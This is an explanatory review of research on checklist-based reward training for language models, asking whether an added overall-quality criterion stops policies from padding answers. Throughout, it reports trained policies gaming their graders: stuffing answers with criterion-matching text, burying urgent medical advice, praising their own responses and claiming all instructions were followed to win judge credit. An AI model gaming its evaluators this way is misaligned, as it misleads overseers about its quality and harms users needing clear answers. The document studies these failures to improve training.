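# Whether an overall-quality item stops checklist padding in reinforcement learning

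## How checklist rewards and overall-quality items work in training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. It works best when a program can score the answers, for example by testing code with a compiler or checking arithmetic against an answer key. There is no answer key for a question about a child's fever or a request for a cover letter, so researchers use checklists, also known as rubrics. A checklist is a set of weighted criteria for one prompt. A second language model, the judge, marks whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the marks into a single number, the reward.

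A policy can raise this reward by adding material that satisfies criteria, even if the user has no use for it. One proposed remedy is to add an overall-quality item, a criterion used for every prompt, under which the judge marks the response as a whole. How much this item can help depends on how policy updates are calculated from the judge's verdicts.

### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the standard version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts, a language model used a reference answer to write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One medical prompt is about the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a man with severe metabolic acidosis. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours is an essential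 criterion, and mentioning that his base deficit points to severe acidosis is an optional one.

In training, the policy (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged each response, and its verdicts determined that response's reward. The training algorithm used the 16 rewards to adjust the policy. This process repeated with new prompts for 300 steps in all.

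In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of checklist training in medicine, science, dialogue and writing, the judge receives the prompt, the response and a numbered list of criteria. Its instructions, which the paper reproduces in full, tell it to evaluate each criterion independently and return only true or false for each. Other researchers query the judge once per criterion, as in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026). Either way, the judge can't record that a response rambles unless a criterion mentions it.

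Judges also make mistakes, and some make many more than others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel 83% of the time and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B 92%. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five judges and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the model's test scores.

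### The weighted sum

The usual reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight. For a checklist of m criteria,

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues named this explicit aggregation. The division puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, however long its checklist. They replaced their labels with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Some checklists instead give bad behaviour a negative weight. In that case *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalty, divides by the positive weights alone and cuts off any result below 0 or above 1.

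An invented example shows the sum at work. Someone writes: "I cut my hand on a rusty gate yesterday. My last tetanus shot was 12 years ago. Do I need to do anything?" One response reads:

> Yes. Get a tetanus booster today or tomorrow, from a clinic or a pharmacy. Until then, wash the cut with soap and water and keep it covered.

Another reads:

> Tetanus is a serious illness caused by bacteria that live in soil and dust, not by rust itself. Clean the wound thoroughly with soap and water. Watch for signs of infection, including redness, swelling, warmth, pus and fever. Early symptoms of tetanus include jaw stiffness, difficulty swallowing and muscle spasms. Good nutrition and hydration support healing. Adults generally need boosters every ten years, so consider reviewing your vaccination history with a healthcare provider at your next visit.

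| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get a booster now | 3 | met | unmet |
| Advises washing the cut with soap and water | 2 | met | met |
| Lists signs of infection | 2 | unmet | met |
| Describes early symptoms of tetanus | 2 | unmet | met |
| Explains that bacteria, not rust, cause tetanus | 1 | unmet | met |
| **Reward** | | **5/10 = 0.5** | **7/10 = 0.7** |

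The long response scores higher even though it omits the one thing the user needed to hear. If its last sentence said "get a booster today", it would score a perfect 1.0 despite leaving the answer until the end. This is an example of criterion-stuffing, which means adding material to a response because it satisfies criteria, even though it makes the response less focused and harder to read. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of medical question answering, describes the same incentive. When the judge can only mark criteria as met or unmet, a longer answer covers more of them and gets more credit, even if some of what it adds is unsupported.

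### From rewards to a changed policy

Most of this work uses an algorithm called GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO never asks whether a reward is good in absolute terms. It compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

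The training update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the tetanus question, two like the short one and two like the long one. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each short response gets an advantage of −1 and each long one gets +1, so the update makes responses like the long one more likely.

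In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. The update therefore makes both the sentence that earned the points and the sentence about nutrition and hydration, which earned none, more likely.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Such ties become more common as a policy improves on its checklists. In *ConRub-Med*, the rate of exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO implementations usually also penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* left that penalty out of its main runs.

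### Three ways to bring in a judgment of the whole response

**An added item.** The simplest change is to append one criterion to every checklist. If the item has weight v, and h is 1 when the judge marks it met and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ + v·h) / (w₁ + … + wₘ + v)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests an overall-quality item that covers whether the response answers what the user asked, stays in scope and suits the person asking. The item's weight is the total weight of the other items divided by a number between two and five, so it makes up between a third and a sixth of the new total. A response that fails this item keeps all the points it earned on the others.

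That last detail limits what the item can do. Suppose the tetanus checklist has an added item of weight 2.5, and the judge passes the short response on it and fails the long one. The short response now scores 7.5/12.5, or 0.60, and the long one scores 7/12.5, or 0.56, so their order flips. But the version of the long response that mentions the booster in its last sentence scores 10/12.5, or 0.80, and still wins despite failing the item. An added item reverses a comparison only when its weight exceeds the extra points gained from padding.

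For the overall-quality item to affect training under GRPO, the judge must also give different verdicts on it to responses in the same group. If all the responses pass or all fail, the item shifts or rescales their rewards equally, and the advantages are the same as they would be without it.

**A separate overall score.** Here the judge grades the response in a call of its own, without seeing the checklist, and the reward is an average of the two results. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use

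R = (C + α·G) / (1 + α)

where C is the checklist score, G is the judge's grade from 0 to 10 divided by 10, and α sets how much the grade counts. (For prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, they add a third term.) Their reason for pairing the two is that a judge working through criteria one at a time can miss how the parts of a response fit together, while a single grade is harder to interpret and less reliable on strict instructions.

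A grade on a scale separates responses more finely than a yes or no, so ties are less likely. Its influence still depends on its weight, α. If the judge gives the short tetanus response 8 and the long one 5, then with α = 1 the short response wins by 0.65 to 0.60; with α = 0.5 the long one wins by 0.63 to 0.60. The weight matters in practice because Weng and colleagues lowered α steadily during training, as they thought a general grade helps most early on.

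**A whole-checklist score.** In this version the judge reads the full checklist, does the combining itself and returns one grade:

R = J(prompt, response, checklist), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Gunjal and colleagues called this implicit aggregation. Their judge saw the criteria with their labels and rated the response from 1 to 10, under an instruction to consider the criteria "holistically". Because no formula fixes the value of any single criterion, the judge could give the long tetanus response a 3 for omitting the booster, or a high score for its detail. Developers can no longer trace a reward back to particular criteria, but they don't have to choose weights by hand, an approach that Gunjal and colleagues found could be brittle.

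A whole-checklist score replaces the weighted sum, whereas an added overall-quality item is just one more term in it. An experiment on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, even though both are often called "holistic".

### Why the reward can rise while quality falls

A checklist reward is a measurable proxy for the quality that developers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while moving away from that quality. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare reward hacking to overfitting. A checklist is one estimate of what matters for a prompt, and a policy optimized hard enough against it starts to fit the estimate's quirks.

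Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes of misplaced rewards. The judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, which a better judge can partly fix. The checklist may also leave something out, in which case even a perfect judge rewards the wrong response. Checklists tend to omit faults, because a writer can easily name the facts and warnings a good answer should contain but cannot list all the ways an answer might be bloated, tangential or subtly false. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, they found that criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those requiring the judge to verify correctness, or requiring something to be absent, carried 8.6%.

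The weighted sum adds an incentive of its own, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives from the formula. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy meets criterion i, the expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Raising any pᵢ by ten percentage points earns the same reward per unit of weight, however hard the criterion is. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but the model can easily add a reminder to drink fluids. If the two criteria have equal weight, adding reminders is the easiest way for a policy to increase its reward. This doesn't prove that training will lead a policy to do so, but the study's trained policy did answer "My baby has a fever" with some 10,900 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

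Detecting reward hacking requires a measure that the policy was not trained on. In medicine, researchers often use HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses it to calculate two scores. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-consensus criteria, held out from training, about whether the response gets the main decision right and suits the user. A language model grades both, so appropriateness is only an estimate of physicians' judgment. Another check is a rubric-free comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two responses without a checklist. The sign of reward hacking is that coverage rises while appropriateness falls, or while rubric-free judges come to prefer the untrained model.

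Researchers disagree about whether an overall-quality item stops a policy from learning to pad its responses to meet checklist criteria. Supporters argue that checklists don't measure whether a response is focused and fits the request, and that a policy will learn these qualities once they are rewarded. Sceptics reply that a fallible model scores this item too, and that the policy will learn to exploit the biases in its scores as well as the checklist. Others blame the weighted sum, which lets points from easy criteria make up for a missed decision. They would change how the criteria are combined before adding new ones.

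## What models trained on a checklist alone learn to write

Everyone in this dispute accepts that training a policy on a checklist alone can make its answers worse. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where several groups found that the policy learned to write much longer answers that met more criteria but were less useful to the user. Results in science and dialogue are more mixed, and the same training helped on writing tasks.

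### One set of answers, two verdicts

Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained four policies on prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset with checklists written by language models. Two policies trained on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini judged one policy during training and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged the other. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared each policy's answers with the original model's.

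For the medical policy trained under the stronger judge, the panel's verdict depended on whether it could see the checklist. With the checklist, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
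| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a more extreme result in *Eat Your Precision* with the same starting model and dataset. They used a different training judge but gave their rubric-free judge the same instructions. Their medical policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model, and its conciseness rating fell from 5.58 to 1.14. Their science policy won 38.6%, close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their stronger judge.

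These win rates depend partly on how researchers word the judge's instructions. Both groups told the judge to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. When Ryu and colleagues used different instructions to judge policies trained on some of their alternative rewards, one policy's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They did not report the plain checklist policy's win rate under those instructions, so it might lose by less there. Showing that answers got worse therefore requires another kind of evidence, such as the physicians' criteria described below.

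### What the extra text contains

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In Ryu and colleagues' version, it grew from 2,432 to 9,195. They split each answer into units of about a sentence and had GPT-5.4 mark which units were factually correct and necessary to address the checklist. The share that met both criteria fell from 46.6% to 25.5%.

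In one of their examples, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained policy explains the link, lists some drugs, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note about severe allergic reactions, signs off again, and repeats much the same causes and drugs under the heading "Detailed Information". After another farewell, it starts a section headed "Detailed Medication Guidance". It has suggested the antihistamine cetirizine four times by the time the printed answer breaks off, partway through an entry on a decongestant.

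Models can also pad their answers with hedging. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of designing prompts and checklists together, answers to the original prompts grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters during training, and the amount of hedging more than doubled.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the padding to criteria that reward the presence of something, which carry 90.2% of the checklist weight. More than half of that weight is for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Most of the rest is for lists of items, style requirements and safety disclaimers. Training raised the policy's score on presence criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the criteria for correctness and for leaving things out fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

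Scores rose most on the criteria that were easiest to meet. They rose by 35 percentage points for safety disclaimers and 23 for merely mentioning a topic, but only 12.5 for specific statements, which require knowledge of the fact in question. This is roughly what one would expect from the weighted sum's incentive. Style criteria fit the pattern less well, rising by under 6 points, though the untrained model already met more than half of them.

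To see how padding relates to errors, the researchers tracked answers to the same prompts through training. As answers met more presence criteria, they grew longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). But the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false. Longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

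These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of their four policies only once. The problem was also milder when they tested the same medical policy on HealthBench, where its overall rating fell by 0.24. They link the smaller effects to HealthBench's criteria, which put more weight on avoiding faults. Those criteria can't explain the smaller fall in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy was never trained on them and the rubric-free judges weren't given them. A more likely reason is that the policy padded less on HealthBench's prompts, where its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

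### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

The physicians' criteria in HealthBench offer a test that does not rely on a judge's general impression. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a policy that improved on one set of HealthBench criteria while getting much worse on another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical checklists for 300 steps, and repeated the run with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no role in computing the training reward, scored the results:

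| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Mean length (characters) | 3,000 | 11,700 |

The larger Qwen3-8B also improved on coverage while its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would conclude that training had worked.

Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested the policy every 50 steps on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, then more slowly to 23.8 at step 300. At 64 prompts per step, the policy had trained on only 3,200 prompts when it lost the first 20 or so points, so stopping training a little early would not have avoided the problem.

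The trained policy often includes the right advice but makes it hard to find. In one emergency case, its instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Such a response can still get full credit on coverage criteria, which test whether the advice is present. The physicians' criteria can test whether a worried reader would find it. One of the two criteria that the policy failed on "My baby has a fever" requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

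Appropriateness fell under all three scoring models, by 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna (from 33.7 to 14.4), and only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's own measure), but it does noticeably worse than they do on criteria about complex responses. In rubric-free comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

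### Testing the reward before training

If the checklist reward favours padding, it should do so even before training. To test this, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each in several ways, and recorded how the reward changed. One edit added the name of a concrete item without discussing it. In the tetanus example, this might mean adding "tetanus immune globulin" without saying what it is or who needs it. Another edit deleted the answer's most important recommendation.

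With the plain weighted sum, the average changes on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient does not need | +0.3 |
| Name only a general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer should not affect its reward, so changes of about one point are hard to tell from noise. By that standard, neither deleting the key advice nor recommending a needless test measurably lowers the reward. Naming a checklist item clearly raises it. Checklists of this kind have around 30 criteria, so each is worth about 3 points on average, and a passing mention adds as much as two average criteria.

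An answer that names an extra item but omits the main advice will therefore usually outscore one that gives the main advice but omits the extra item. The test shows only that a policy could gain reward this way, but the policies trained on this reward did move toward such answers.

In a further edit, the researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion required, and the reward rose by 22.7 points, more than it had from naming items. A policy can therefore pad its answers with true and sensible information, which is harder to recognise as padding than the repetition in the cough answer.

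### Padding and judge error

Some of the reward that a policy gains in training comes from the judge wrongly crediting checklist items that the response doesn't meet, rather than from padding the response to meet more items. Regrading the same responses with a more accurate judge and the same checklist can separate the two, because that judge will reject the false credits but confirm the ones earned by padding.

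Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three members of their panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of these false credits rose from 39% to 65% over training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were crediting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the specific claim.

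In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical checklists with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the model's answers to HealthBench's hardest prompts. Both sets of scores rose at first, but Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Claude did not credit these padded answers, so better judging would have removed much of the reward for writing them.

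Some policies also learn to claim that their responses satisfy the checklist. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), such claims became more common during training, even in responses that lacked the derivation the user had asked for, and the judge could still give those responses high scores. A keyword search for such claims flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses late in training.

A controlled experiment shows that a judge's bias alone can do this damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on health prompts and added a bonus to the reward whenever a response contained self-praise. The resulting policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

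Ordinary training runs can both inflate scores and make answers less appropriate. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained medical policy's coverage rose 17.7 points when Doubao-lite graded it, but only 5.5 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Much of the apparent improvement therefore depended on a lenient judge, and the smaller gain still came with a large loss of appropriateness.

A better judge reduces the loss in overall quality but doesn't eliminate it. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the fall in the medical policy's overall rating shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. The remaining loss is the stronger argument for an overall-quality item, because it persists even when the judge marks the checklist well.

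### Why writing is different

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. HealthBench's criteria don't apply there, so to compare all four domains, the researchers scored appropriateness by whether a response deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is well supported from what is uncertain. They used 200 prompts per domain and again averaged over three seeds. The last two columns of the table come from the edit test, repeated on 300 training prompts in each domain.

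| Domain | Appropriateness before training | Change after training | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine is affected most, according to the researchers, because its checklists reward both empty mentions and real elaboration. Science checklists require things like a derivation from a stated principle, which a mention can't satisfy. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of the 300 science cases. A model trained on science checklists can still earn more reward by elaborating, and its answers became more complete but more repetitive.

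The judges disagreed on whether those science answers are worse. In rubric-free comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy 99% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rated the trained answers as more redundant when it scored redundancy alone, but it gave completeness more weight than the extra length when it chose between whole answers. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy despite its lower appropriateness score.

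The trained policy's writing improved on every measure. Besides the 16-point rise in appropriateness, its score on WritingBench, a benchmark of varied writing tasks, rose from 49.2 to 64.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated its writing better than the untrained model's in 292 of 300 comparisons and never rated it worse.

The edit test would not have predicted this difference. Adding unrequested substance raises the writing reward almost as much as the medical one, and it made the untrained model's writing fail the redundancy question more often than in any other domain. Checklist length can't explain the difference either, since both domains typically have about 30 criteria per prompt, all with positive weights.

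The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text, whereas medical policies add it at the end. In a version of the edit test that placed material inside the answer, they found that position made little difference once the amount of material was the same. However, they could match the amounts for only 12% to 36% of prompts, so their explanation remains possible. Extra material may also be welcome more often in a story or a report than in an answer to a parent whose baby has a fever, but they did not test this. With only four domains, each with its own kind of task and checklist, the study can't determine which difference matters.

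## The case for adding an overall-quality item

Supporters of an overall-quality item argue that policies pad because padding earns points and carries no penalty. In the two datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every criterion has a positive weight, so extra text lowers the reward only if it breaks one of the few criteria about correctness or restraint. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an edit test in which recommending an unnecessary, risky test left the reward almost unchanged because no criterion forbade it.

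Adding the missing criteria is not enough, because no writer can list every fault in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a checklist written before training can miss behaviour that emerges only as the policy changes. For example, someone writing criteria for a question about coughs would not think to forbid signing off several times as "Qwen".

A judge can recognise a bad answer without a list of every possible fault, as the rubric-free judges did when they preferred the untrained medical model. Supporters reason that if a judgment of the whole response can reveal that training went wrong, it should be part of the reward, where it can change what the policy learns. But those judges were frontier models comparing two answers, and a training judge is usually a cheaper model that marks one answer at a time. The argument holds only if the cheaper model's judgment is also good enough.

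The item is also easy to add because it takes only one more line in a prompt the judge already reads, and developers can still see which of the other criteria a response met. Most importantly, it rewards focus, which counters the incentive to write more that the rest of the checklist creates. Once an answer deals properly with the request, a policy can satisfy more of the other criteria by adding text, but the added text can't make the answer more focused.

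### How developers came to add general criteria

The practice began before checklist rewards were common. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model that reads a response along with a list of written principles and returns a single score. They used it to train a policy based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, drawing three of 14 principles at random for each prompt. In early runs, the policy raised its score without improving its answers. It gave high-level advice in place of concrete solutions, praised its own responses, and taught users more than they had asked for, for example by following the solution to a maths problem with similar examples. The researchers added an instruction against each of these three behaviours to the principles that the reward model read.

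They tested the effect on self-praise using pairs of responses that people had already ranked. To mislead the reward model, they added a passage beginning "This response perfectly engages with the instruction", apparently to the worse response in each pair.

| Instructions given to the reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with self-praise added |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
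| Instructions against the observed habits | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The self-praise trick had worked before, but the new instructions made it backfire. Accuracy was higher with the self-praise than without it, which suggests that the reward model was using the praise to identify the worse response rather than evaluating the content better.

This test measured the reward model's choices, not what a policy learned from them. Sun and colleagues also gave longer answers to general questions a bonus of up to 5 points, so their reward both encouraged and discouraged saying more than necessary. In one published sample, a user asks what superposition is in quantum physics and how it relates to entanglement. The model answered in two paragraphs before reinforcement learning, and in four numbered parts and a summary afterwards. One of those parts covered applications, which the user had not asked about.

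Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, moved from forbidding particular habits to describing a good response in general. In their first experiments, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. A model asked for a cover letter, for instance, might describe what a strong one would include, touching on every criterion without writing the letter.

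"Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" adds a "universal requirement" to all 130,000 of its checklists, citing the experience of Sun and colleagues. To meet it, the response must address the request directly, "without excessive or off-topic information not necessary for addressing the user's instruction", and its tone must suit the context. The requirement has a weight of 100, the highest on the paper's scale.

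Adding a general criterion is more telling because they thought it necessary even after a serious attempt to list bad answers in advance. They had models of several sizes answer each prompt, then asked a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail and turn them into criteria. The sample answers came from models that had not trained on the checklists, so they could not show the faults that such training produces.

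A fixed weight of 100 counts for more on a short checklist than on a long one. Three of the checklists they print show how much its share varies:

| Prompt | Weights of the other criteria | Universal requirement's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a greeting into Spanish | 100, 100 | 33% |
| Write a sentence with the word "dense" | 100, 75 | 36% |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service | 100, 90, 80, 75, 75 | 19% |

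Padding can earn the most points on long checklists, where the universal requirement has the least influence. But the dyspraxia checklist has two criteria of its own that discourage padding, one for conciseness and one for leaving out irrelevant information. Together with the universal requirement, they make up nearly half of the checklist's weight.

### What the checklist experiments can show

Viswanathan and colleagues improved their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all five of their benchmarks. However, they don't compare training with and without the universal requirement in either the main experiments or the appendices, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

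Even removing the universal requirement would not have been a clean test, because the judge's instructions for every criterion also told it to consider whether the response was direct, free of excess and suitable in tone. The same instructions ended by telling it to ignore any aspect of quality that the criterion did not imply. The judge would have penalised padding many times if it followed the first instruction, but only under the universal requirement if it followed the last.

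Their training method also gave the model less opportunity to exploit the reward than GRPO does. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the starting model, scored both against the checklist, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the higher-scoring response in each pair. The pairs stayed fixed throughout, whereas under GRPO the policy writes new responses at every step, so a small gain from padding can build up. Success with fixed pairs is therefore weak evidence that the universal requirement would limit padding in a policy trained with GRPO. They left that kind of training to future work.

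Their results show why supporters want to add an overall judgment to a checklist rather than replace the checklist with it. One baseline used the same judge and almost the same instructions but no checklist, so the judge gave each response one overall score. In the table below, the first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two compare its answers with GPT-4's on more ordinary requests.

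| Benchmark | Starting model | Trained on overall score alone | Trained on checklist with universal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, average | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The overall score alone left the model slightly worse on most of these measures and clearly worse on AlpacaEval. This may be partly because the judge missed large differences between responses. For the Spanish translation, it gave 100 both to a correct answer and to a garbled string of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. With the checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. A checklist can catch faults that an overall judgment misses, though it can still miss faults that nobody listed.

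There is only indirect evidence on whether the model trained with the universal requirement padded its answers. Checklist training raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 2.7 points but the length-corrected score by only 0.9, which is consistent with longer answers accounting for part of the gain. The Arena-Hard results point the other way, since correcting for style increased the gain from 3.3 points to 5.6.

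### Criteria against faults seen in training

He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta report in *AdvancedIF* that when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, it added claims to its responses that could persuade the judge, such as "all instructions are followed". They added two criteria to every checklist. The first requires a "clean response without any weird artifacts", with long self-evaluation as the example, and the second requires a complete response, with no final sentence cut off.

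They report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a description and one pair of responses to a teacher's request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes and stops. The one trained without them follows each joke with a note on how it meets the requirements, then adds a note that the whole set does too. It then revises the second joke, reprints the set twice, and starts another copy before the printed text breaks off.

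The contrast is striking, but one example can't show how often either policy behaves this way. The added criteria also weren't the only defence, because He et al. had trained the judge on human experts' verdicts. That training raised the judge's agreement with the experts from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

These criteria also affected the reward more than an item in a weighted sum would. The reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a response that failed either of the added criteria got 0 however well it did on the rest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for giving no reward to responses with known faults than for adding one more item to a weighted sum.

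*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a technical report, gives a more recent example from medicine. Its developers rewarded models for recalling medical knowledge, and early in training the models wrote long, repetitive or circular answers to trigger keyword matches. The developers introduced criteria for "knowledge density" alongside those for content. Repetition lengthens an answer without adding knowledge, so a judge that applied these criteria well would mark it down. The developers also wrote separate correctness criteria as a "circuit breaker" for the whole evaluation.

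Most of these additions target a fault the developers had already seen. Only the universal requirement resembles the overall-quality item that supporters have in mind, which is also meant to catch new faults. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that developers who write instructions one at a time cannot foresee every situation a model will meet in training. This is a reason to want a general item, but it does not show that a judge can apply one well.

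### When the item makes padding unprofitable

Whether an overall-quality item deters padding depends on its weight, on how many criteria the padding wins, and on how often the judge notices. Suppose a checklist has n criteria of weight 1 and an added item of weight v. If a response meets s of the criteria and passes the item with probability p, its expected reward is

(s + v·p) / (n + v)

Now suppose padding wins m more criteria and lowers the probability of passing the item by d. The expected reward changes by

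(m − v·d) / (n + v)

The denominator is always positive, so padding pays only if

m > v·d

If the judge always passes the focused answer and always fails the padded one, d is 1, and padding raises the score only if it gains more than v criteria. Real judges are less consistent. If one passes the focused answer 70% of the time and the padded answer 30% of the time, d is 0.4, and the item deters padding only 40% as strongly as it would if d were 1.

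*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets the item's weight by dividing the total weight of the checklist by the number of broad groups into which the researchers sorted its criteria. For 27 equal criteria in three groups, this gives v = 9, a quarter of the new total of 36. Padding then pays only if m is greater than 9d:

| Fall in the chance of passing the item | Criteria that padding must win to pay |
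|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1 |
| 20 percentage points | 2 |
| 50 percentage points | 5 |
| 100 percentage points | 10 |

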